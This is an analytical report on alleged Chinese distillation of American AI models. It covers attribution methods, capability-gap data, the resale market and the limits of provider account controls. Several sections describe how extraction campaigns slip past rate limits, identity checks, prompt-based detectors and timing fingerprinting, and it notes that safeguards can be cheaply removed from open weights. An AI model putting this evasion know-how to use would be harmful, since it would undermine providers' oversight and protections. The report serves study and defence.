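China's embassy in Washington dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", according to Uren. A spokesman told the Associated Press that China valued intellectual property rights and opposed the unjustified suppression of its companies, as Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports.

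The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, the day after the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

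Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting in cases that did amount to such theft. It made no concrete commitments. The offer may have little effect, given Sokhansanj's doubts that American law treats such copying as theft. The two governments would first have to agree on which conduct counts as theft.

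The charge of a double standard has some substance. Elon Musk's admission in court about xAI and OpenAI's models is the clearest public evidence that one American developer has distilled another's models, and his remark that AI companies generally do this suggests that xAI was not alone. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also describes distilling other AI systems as common in legitimate work. American academics do it openly. Muennighoff's team, which included Stanford researchers, trained a Chinese model on Gemini's reasoning, much as the Shanghai team trained one on o1's answers. Johnson adds that American developers built their own models largely from other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment.

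The ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models is weaker support for the charge. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that trains on its answers breaks no rule. Cursor is also an imperfect parallel. Its maker, Anysphere, acknowledged building a product on an open-weight Moonshot model, but adapting published weights is different from distilling a closed model through its API.

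A fair comparison is between xAI and a Chinese company that broke the same terms, and the main difference between them is access. An American rival can open an account in its own name and violate only the clause on competing models, whereas a developer in China has to evade Anthropic's regional block before it can use Claude at all. Disguised accounts are therefore good evidence that a Chinese company evaded the block but weaker evidence that it was distilling, since its engineers would need the same disguise to have Claude fix their code.

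## Model comparisons: how much rivals owe to copying, and what copies can do

A company can collect millions of answers through disguised accounts and still gain little from them. Researchers have examined the finished models to find out how much Chinese developers gained. Some check whether a model's writing resembles that of a model it may have copied, and others measure how far Chinese models trail American ones.

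### What depends on the answer

If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to distillation, cutting them off from American models should leave them well behind within a few releases. That would justify checks and limits that burden honest customers. It would also mean that China is weaker on its own than its models make it appear. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers overestimated Soviet missile production and planned their defence badly as a result.

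If Chinese developers owe little to distillation, the same checks would burden customers without slowing China much. Nathan Lambert leans towards this view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect. The allegations of false accounts and broken contracts don't depend on how much distillation helped.

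Distillation's share of progress is hard to define, because distillation and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Suppose a model solves none of a set of hard programming tasks. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises its score to 20 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 70. Reinforcement learning alone would have achieved nothing, because the model would never have solved a task and received a reward. Removing distillation would therefore lower the final score by 70 points, and removing reinforcement learning would lower it by 50. Those contributions add up to 120 points, although the total gain was only 70.

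Suppose that a free open-weight teacher could have raised the score to 15 per cent, and reinforcement learning could have taken it from there to 65. In that case, the American teacher was worth only 5 points. The useful question for policy is how good a Chinese model would have been by the same date if its developer had used the next best teacher.

### Identifying a teacher from a student's writing

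*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that similarity between a student model's answers and those of each candidate teacher was not enough to identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared each student with an earlier version of the same model. For every candidate teacher they computed:

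Score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers − student's loss on the same answers

Suppose the loss per token on teacher A's answers fell from 1.4 in the earlier version to 0.9 in the student, while the loss on teacher B's answers fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the earlier version. The score is the drop in loss, which is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

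In tests on 19 small student models with known teachers, this method identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But when the researchers removed R1's reasoning traces and kept only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide their full traces, so the method is weakest for the teachers in dispute.

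The method was also much worse at deciding whether a model had learned from any of the candidates. A threshold chosen on the small students classified 85.5 per cent of their cases correctly but only 53.6 per cent of the cases involving released models, barely better than chance. Adjusting the threshold on other students of R1 raised this to 92.9 per cent, but investigators can make that adjustment only if they already have several known students of the suspected teacher.

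Investigators often lack an earlier version of the model, and developers usually continue training after distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only text. It counts short grammatical sequences and checks whether the student is closer to a candidate teacher than the other candidates are. On four sets of prompts, it traced all 12 descendants of two small R1 students back to R1, including ten that had received further training without any more of R1's answers. On conversational prompts, the method of Rawat and colleagues detected R1 in at most four of the 12.

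A teacher's habits can thus survive reinforcement learning, at least in small models whose teacher shows its reasoning. In *Poster* (2026), a test that pooled many answers separated distilled models from independent ones perfectly, but the signal shrank when the students trained on paraphrases of the teacher's text. A negative result therefore cannot clear a developer of copying. An earlier method, in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), also traced one student model back to R1, but the paper claims only that the method can identify a teacher "to some extent".

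Results for models with undisclosed training are harder to interpret. Rawat and colleagues ranked OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. R1 also used unusual characters, as o1 does. These results give some support to OpenAI's old suspicion about DeepSeek. But the same method ranked R1 and QwQ highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to compare it with, and they suspect that all these models are related through o1. They call the findings preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study.

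### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude

An appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison with the accused companies' recent models. The researchers had samples of the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave several open-weight models the opening words of a sample, let each model continue freely and measured whether it drifted towards the source's style.

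Moonshot's Kimi K3 worded its final answers more like Opus's on 29 of 30 problems after it received the first 1 per cent of an Opus trace, sometimes only four tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on other questions. Inkling, an American open-weight model that served as a control, barely changed. Kimi K3 did not shift significantly when it received the start of an Inkling trace, so the effect was specific to Opus in this comparison.

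The reasoning itself changed less. A classifier tried to tell each model's traces from Opus's by style, where a score of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. An Opus opening lowered the classifier's score from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3 and from 0.99 to 0.94 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. These drops are small, but the classifier scored between 0.92 and 0.96 when separating Kimi K2.6 from its predecessor, K2.5. With an Opus opening, GLM-5.2 was therefore about as close to Opus in style as K2.6 was to K2.5.

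The models also picked up some of Opus's mannerisms, such as variations on "let me reconsider". GLM-5.2 shared none of Opus's most characteristic phrases when it reasoned unaided, but when it was given an opening written by Opus, the two had 15 of 65 in common. Kimi K3 had 12 of 68 in common with GPT-5.6 Sol when it reasoned unaided.

None of the models had memorised the traces. Even Kimi K3, which came closest, would have needed about 10 billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis cannot establish distillation, because it covers few problems and relies on imperfectly recovered traces and on outside services to run the models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 seem to have learned a Claude-like style that a few words can bring out, but it is not known where they learned it.

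Such a comparison can fail to detect that one model was trained on another's output. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the model's fine-tuning. Yet the classifier separated Inkling from K2.5 almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 or higher. A distinctive style is therefore poor evidence that a model was not trained on a rival's output. Inkling is also an imperfect control, since any Claude-like habits in K2.5 could have passed to it.

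### Resemblance without distillation

A model can pick up another model's habits from public text, even if its developer never sent that model a request. People publish AI-written essays, code and conversations, and developers collect them when they gather web pages for training. DeepSeek found many OpenAI answers in its web data. A model trained on enough text written by Claude might adopt Claude's phrases or even call itself Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers fine-tuned them on its output, including reasoning traces. Public text is less likely to explain why a model's reasoning resembles reasoning that another model's provider hides, although some older models showed their reasoning traces and developers have published large collections of those traces.

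Comparing a model with its earlier version helps rule out web text as an explanation, because both versions probably trained on similar pages. The check is weaker when the versions are far apart in time, since the share of AI-written text on the web may have grown in between.

A model can also pick up habits from an open-weight model. Without any prompting, GLM-5.2's reasoning was closer in style to Kimi K2.5's than to Opus's, and Zhipu could train on K2.5's answers because its weights are public. The influence crosses borders in both directions. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Models may also share habits because their developers bought training material from the same vendor.

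Even when investigators correctly identify the teacher model, they do not learn how much of its output was used to train the student. If 32 examples leave a detectable trace, a small experiment by one team and a large extraction campaign could produce the same test result.

### The gap between the best models

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models over time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP estimated the values up to November 2025 by eye from a chart, so each could be off by about a point.

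| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| 2026, Claude Fable 5 (163) against Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

The large narrowing of the gap happened before February 2025. The earliest campaign that companies or agencies have described dates from autumn 2024, so the alleged campaigns overlap only with the end of the narrowing. But R1 caused a jump at the end, and DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers to train it.

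Since then the best Chinese score has risen by about 19 points, from 139 to 158, and the best American score by about 21. Nearly all the alleged campaigns fall within these months, yet the gap has not clearly shrunk. This timing fits poorly with the view that distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, but does not refute it, because the gap might have grown much wider if Chinese developers had lost access to American models.

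The index cannot show whether copying caused the convergence, because many other things also changed, including the supply of chips, the size of training runs and the spread of reinforcement learning. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation, and it acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains. The lead also changes sharply whenever either side releases a model, so measuring a month earlier or later could give quite a different result. Lambert adds that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are. They may be closer in cybersecurity, where the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China argue that a six-month American lead no longer exists.

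A sudden loss of access would be more informative. If a provider blocked nearly all distillation and the accused companies' next models improved more slowly, that would be good evidence that the companies had depended on it. But a distiller can switch to another provider, as Anthropic says Zhipu did, so one company's defences are unlikely to provide a clear test.

### Estimates of distillation's share

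The American official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing was anonymous, as were the two people who told Reuters it was one factor among several. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, why distillation appeals to Chinese teams that are short of computing power. They can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and train on it repeatedly. Lambert similarly describes API access as a way to obtain more computing power when chips are scarce. If so, tighter chip controls make distillation more valuable.

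Independent researchers who have written about distillation mostly consider it useful but secondary. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the much larger collections, mainly MiniMax's, could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning. Even so, he did not consider distillation crucial for these companies, partly because training on a new teacher model's answers can unexpectedly make a student model worse.

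By August, Lambert thought distillation mattered less than before because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing part of a model's final performance. He expects a teacher model's answers to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He infers from the release dates that Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which contradicts the White House's charge against Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers rejected the charge for lack of evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

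Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the real leaps come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and that losing access to Western models would not particularly harm this work in China. But Beren concedes that a model needs some initial success before reinforcement learning can begin, and that distilled data can provide it. So the argument holds only if Chinese developers can get that initial data elsewhere. They probably can for mathematics and ordinary programming, where good open-weight teacher models exist, but they may struggle in fields where only the American frontier models succeed.

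The strongest public evidence that copying played a larger role is a report by the news site The Information, which cited people with direct knowledge of the matter. According to Deccan Chronicle's summary, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both released in October. If the report is accurate, two of China's best developers still found an American model's outputs worth training on long after they had mastered reinforcement learning. The report does not establish how much worse their models would have been without those outputs.

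Companies probably vary in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack data, and that China's large technology companies need distillation much less. It noted at the time that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba of it. A large company may therefore distil too, but the accusation doesn't show that it depends on doing so.

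Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to doubt that Chinese developers caught up by being more inventive. Many of the most important innovations came from the companies with the most computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Chinese developers have therefore probably replicated a great deal. But replication includes reading papers and studying open models, so this evidence supports the claim that they are followers much more than the claim that they depend on distillation.

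The evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, especially with new skills. It does not support the agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" of the developers' work.

### Safeguards and hacking skills

The strength of a Chinese model's safeguards matters more to someone who wants to misuse it than how the model acquired its skills. DeepSeek's own tests showed that R1 depended heavily on filters that do not come with the weights, and retraining can remove the safeguards built into the model. According to the House committees, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power, which a criminal group could easily afford. American open-weight models have the same weakness, so it comes from publishing weights, not from distillation.

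The committees are concerned about Zhipu's model because of its skill at hacking. They report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, identified it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. This ranking does not by itself establish how dangerous the model is. The committees also cite an American frontier developer, which found that the model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

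This is weak evidence that distillation spreads hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu failed to learn hacking from Fable and turned to weaker or less protected models. Either those models were good enough or Zhipu developed most of the skill itself. Either way, protecting the most capable model did not stop Zhipu from reaching a similar level soon afterwards.

The committees also cite South Korea, where intruders breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports attribute the attacks to someone using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can use such models, but nobody has established that the attacker relied on anything DeepSeek learned from an American model.

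Wildeford and Bearman worry that American companies could use a capable Chinese model with few safeguards to justify releasing their own models less cautiously. Several of these companies decide whether to release a model by assessing how much risk it would add to what is already available, and the Chinese model would make that added risk look smaller.

### State and military use

SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The government projects it lists are mostly from 2025 and 2026, after R1 appeared. Wildeford and Bearman summarise two studies of the Chinese military. CSET examined more than 9,000 military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. The Jamestown Foundation found explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models in procurement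 documents, with trials already under way.

Procurement documents are good evidence of what a military wants to buy, but weaker evidence of how well the tools work or how widely units use them. They also do not link military use to distillation. To establish that link, investigators would have to show that a model gained a particular skill from American models' answers and that a military unit relied on that skill. SCSP presents its diagram of the route from American API to state system as a general mechanism and has not traced that route for every model.

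Russian developers are also adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for military use in Ukraine, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study that Wildeford and Bearman cite. The developers run the models on isolated systems to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance. Because the weights are public, they don't need an account with an American or Chinese provider, and stricter controls on Claude or GPT would not affect the models they have already downloaded.

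## Tests of account controls: identity checks, rate limits and traffic monitoring

A company that keeps its weights private can decide who gets an account and how much each account may do. American providers have tightened these controls repeatedly since 2025. Researchers have begun to measure how well they work against someone who uses thousands of accounts at once.

### Blocks by region and owner

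A regional block relies on clues about where a customer is. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes Anthropic's block as the most rigorous. To open an account, a customer needs a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. An intermediary abroad can supply all of these, and the provider sees the intermediary's location instead of the customer's. Qian notes that Singapore used Claude more per head than any other country in April 2026. Some of that use is surely local, so the ranking is only a rough indication of how much traffic comes from elsewhere. Moonshot's alleged network of 5,380 accounts fits this pattern, since Anthropic says most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

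A Chinese company could once avoid the block by buying through a foreign subsidiary. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region it does not serve, wherever that entity operates. The rule works best on customers who truthfully declare their owners, such as multinationals with auditors and legal departments, and is much weaker against shell companies. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy reseller through a shell company that has no obvious link to MiniMax and does not disclose the relationship. To catch this, a provider would need reliable ownership records for every corporate customer, and many countries do not publish them.

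### Identity checks

In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts because fraudsters exploited these account types most often. In April it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Signs of resale or of use from an excluded country can trigger this check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. Qian, who uses Claude in mainland China, writes that she has not triggered a check.

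An identity check can confirm that a real person opened an account, but not who sends requests from it afterwards. Qian reports that suppliers get past these checks with forged documents or by recruiting real people in poorer countries. She bases her description of the recruiting on informal conversations and desk research, and doesn't estimate its scale. In a similar trade, she reports, iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by their eyes, sold for under $30 each.

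At $30 per identity, 25,000 accounts would cost $750,000. That is more than the $480,000 estimated earlier for the answers in 16 million exchanges, so identity checks could noticeably raise the cost of a campaign. The increase depends on how long each account stays open. An account that sends 26 requests a day for 45 days makes about 1,170 exchanges, so the identity adds less than 3 cents to each. If the provider closes the account after two hours, it makes only about two exchanges, and the identity adds about $14 to each. Identity checks are therefore worth much more to a provider that detects distillers quickly, though they do nothing against stolen API keys.

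### The resale market

Most people who need an intermediary use a proxy reseller. Qian lists the buyers as professors, students, technology company employees, independent developers, hobbyists, businesses and smaller resellers. They usually pay through the Chinese services WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) says cryptocurrency also helps the market function, though Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so has a commercial interest in this claim.

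Academic papers offer more systematic evidence of reseller use, because researchers often publish their code. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used commercial language models, at least 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. They then searched public code for the same resellers and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

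Estimates of the market's size are rough. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Despite this uncertainty, the resellers' customers must far outnumber the seven developers that Anthropic accused in September. Most are therefore not distillers, but a few distillers could still account for a large share of the requests.

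These resellers charge less than the official price, although blocking a product usually makes it more expensive. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracks 49 of them and finds a median discount of 97.8 per cent at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Qian explains that resellers split up flat-rate subscriptions and other people's unused quotas, and that some use stolen cards. Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model, or save customers' exchanges and sell them as training data.

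Several Chinese developers have said that resellers make their real profit from the saved exchanges. Qian could not verify that resellers sell them systematically, but Anthropic later reported that SenseTime had bought such transcripts. The MiniMax reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect exchanges.

Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some of the accounts that Alibaba allegedly used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Such networks also use cloud platforms, which hides part of their traffic from Anthropic. Aggregators, which legitimately offer many developers' models through one interface, can further obscure where requests come from. According to Anthropic, many of the conversations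 that Xiaomi replayed to Claude came from aggregators popular with American and European users. The content of those conversations would have looked like the work of Western developers.

Resellers' customers also risk getting a different model from the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested whether 24 connections sold by three resellers provided the advertised model, and 11 failed. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

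*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 resellers. Answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The sample included only resellers that have an English interface and accept cards or PayPal, so it is weak evidence about the Chinese market. Five resellers also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests.

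Model swapping also hurts distillers, who may pay for Claude's answers and end up training on a weaker model's. This gives large distillers a reason to run their own accounts.

### What a rate limit can do

A rate limit restricts one account at a time, so it has little effect on somebody with thousands of them. In the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June, the average was:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ (25,000 accounts × 45 days) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

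A developer with a coding assistant can easily send that many in a morning. Anthropic's September figures give averages for other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

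No cap high enough for honest developers' work would have affected the first three. Such a cap could have affected the last, because 860 requests a day is heavy use even for a programmer with several coding agents. A cap of 200 would have forced the operators to spread that day's traffic over 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

The number of accounts a distiller needs is its daily requests divided by the daily cap on each account. The campaign in the first row made 640,000 requests a day. A cap of 1,000 would require 640 accounts, a cap of 100 would require 6,400, and a cap of 10 would require 64,000. Only the cap of 10 would require more accounts than the operators already had, and it would make the service useless for most paying developers.

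A per-account cap can limit what a thief gets from one stolen key before the owner notices, and it forces the people running a campaign to buy more identities. But it doesn't cap the total they collect across accounts, and it hardly hinders a distiller who needs only a few thousand well-chosen answers.

Anthropic now also sets tighter limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, according to 许's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Since 24 September 2026 the company has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. These measures do not affect most customers, but they work only on accounts that Anthropic has already recognised as suspicious.

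### Detecting a campaign from its prompts

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried to recognise extraction from the text of the prompts alone. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming prompts with batches of earlier, ordinary ones:

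Score = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the ordinary batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If all three averages are 0.5, the score is zero and nothing looks unusual. If instead the new prompts average 0.7 in similarity to each other but only 0.4 to the ordinary ones, the score is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4. The researchers set the alarm at the score that only 5 per cent of comparisons between ordinary batches exceeded, so the detector needs no examples of extraction.

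The detector was tested on prompts from four published extraction methods, paired with ordinary prompts in 14 combinations. It wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches and caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from an extractor. When the extractor's share was 10 per cent, it caught 93.7 per cent of batches, and at 5 per cent it caught 59 per cent. Detection was much worse in small batches. In a test on five of the combinations, with an extractor's share of 5 per cent, the detector caught 74.4 per cent of batches of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2 per cent of batches of 100. An account that sends 26 prompts a day needs 58 days to fill the larger batch, so a provider would have to pool prompts from many accounts, and an alarm would then not identify which accounts were extracting.

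Liu and colleagues also let the extractor adapt by choosing prompts that resembled ordinary traffic. At a 5 per cent share, detection fell from 84 per cent to between 70 and 78 per cent. The adaptation also reduced the student model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. The experiment covered a single task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers expect that stronger evasion is possible.

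The detector has a more serious weakness if distillers are already using the service when the provider collects its sample of ordinary traffic. When extraction prompts made up 5 per cent of that sample, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of innocent batches and caught only 0.3 per cent of batches that contained 5 per cent extraction prompts. A provider that has served disguised distillers for a year may have trouble finding a clean sample.

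Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, set a harder test with about a million real chat messages. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, each sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. The method of Liu and colleagues caught a campaign of mathematics prompts in 60 per cent of weeks, but it also raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent of weeks, although Khilar had set it for a rate of 1 per cent. Real users' interests change from week to week, which a fixed collection of prompts does not capture.

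Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose prompts depart from past traffic in the same direction. In a final test on 17 weeks of held-back data, it caught campaigns built from public datasets in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. A variant caught 50 to 96 per cent of campaigns that added ordinary prompts as cover. No version caught a campaign made of real users' prompts selected for their usefulness. Campaigns that escaped all the detectors again gained less, giving the student model at most 42 per cent of the improvement from an easily detected campaign. The student had only 360 million parameters, so a larger one might lose less.

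Account controls are limited partly because no test can distinguish a campaign from honest groups that behave exactly like it. Suppose such groups appear in 20 per cent of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks. The test can then flag the honest groups in at most 5 per cent of the weeks they appear, so it can catch the campaign at most 5 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies when a reseller passes on real customers' requests, because their prompts may be indistinguishable from anybody else's.

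Campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the monitored accounts in Khilar's main tests. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5 per cent or less. Distillers probably make up much less than 2.5 per cent of a large provider's accounts, so the high detection rates in both studies are poor guides to how well a company could detect them from prompts alone.

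### Linking accounts by timing

When Khilar's prompt monitor did raise an alarm, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, examines whether a provider can find the remaining accounts from when requests arrive and answers finish.

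Suppose that 40 accounts are each busy a fifth of the time. If their users are independent, the number busy at any moment varies widely around an average of eight. If one program with eight parallel processes runs all 40, almost exactly eight are busy at every moment, because an account falls idle only when a process moves on to another. A ratio expresses the difference:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the accounts' separate variances

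Each account's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 accounts add up to 6.4. For independent users, the numerator is also about 6.4, so R is close to 1. For the program, R is close to 0. The study combines this measure with others that suit different ways of sharing out requests.

When the method was given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it ranked the others accurately within 20 minutes for several common kinds of traffic sharing. It placed a randomly chosen account from the campaign above a randomly chosen account from outside it 92 to 100 per cent of the time. These tests included 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from the records of a commercial AI service. In those records, the method also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that looked like genuine resellers. It did much worse without known accounts to start from. A blind search of the same records failed to find the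 campaigns that Khilar had planted.

Some ways of organising traffic leave no timing trace. They do not reduce a distiller's throughput under loose rate limits, but under tight limits with few parallel connections they cut it to between 55 and 61 per cent of the original. A rate limit that cannot stop a campaign may therefore still help a provider detect it by pushing the distiller to switch between accounts.

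Timing shows only that several accounts share software. A company that spreads its own work over ten accounts produces the same pattern as a distiller, so the provider still needs evidence of purpose, such as the prompts sent from the accounts or who pays for them.

### False alarms among ten million accounts

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about 81 per cent of the flagged accounts would be honest.

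| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 25,000 | 23,750 |
| Honest | 9,975,000 | 99,750 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 123,500 |

Only 23,750 of the 123,500 flagged accounts belong to distillers, so if the provider closed them all, it would lose about four honest customers for each distiller it removed. It could ask the flagged users for identification instead. If one honest user in 20 refused or failed the check, almost 5,000 would still lose access, and a distiller with bought identities might pass.

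Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few distillers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector would flag 9,975 honest accounts, and about 70 per cent of all flags would be correct. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.1 per cent for its classifiers and tens of thousands of bans, some within two hours of an account's first attempt. However, a rate per request is different from a rate per account. If a classifier wrongly blocked one honest request in 1,000 at random, a developer who sent 26 requests a day would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one wrong block in a month.

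Real mistakes fall mainly on people whose work resembles extraction, such as those who test models for a living. When Khilar simulated honest teams running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the prompt monitor flagged them in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillers. Under Anthropic's current rules, a customer whose request is wrongly blocked also pays for that request.

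Stricter controls cost the provider money too. According to 许, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and given up meaningful revenue. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million. A provider that ignores distillation keeps those customers, so a company with weaker finances may be tempted to look less closely.

### Privacy and users in excluded countries

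Each control requires customers to give up some privacy. An identity check collects a document and an image of a face, and a prompt monitor processes what customers write. Traffic timing reveals less, although the length of an answer can still hint at its content. Customers of resellers are much more exposed, because the reseller can store every prompt and answer. Qian reports that some Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail based on leaked exchanges. She adds that when someone is recruited to pass a face check for an AI account, criminals can reuse the image to open a bank account, leaving that person to deal with the consequences.

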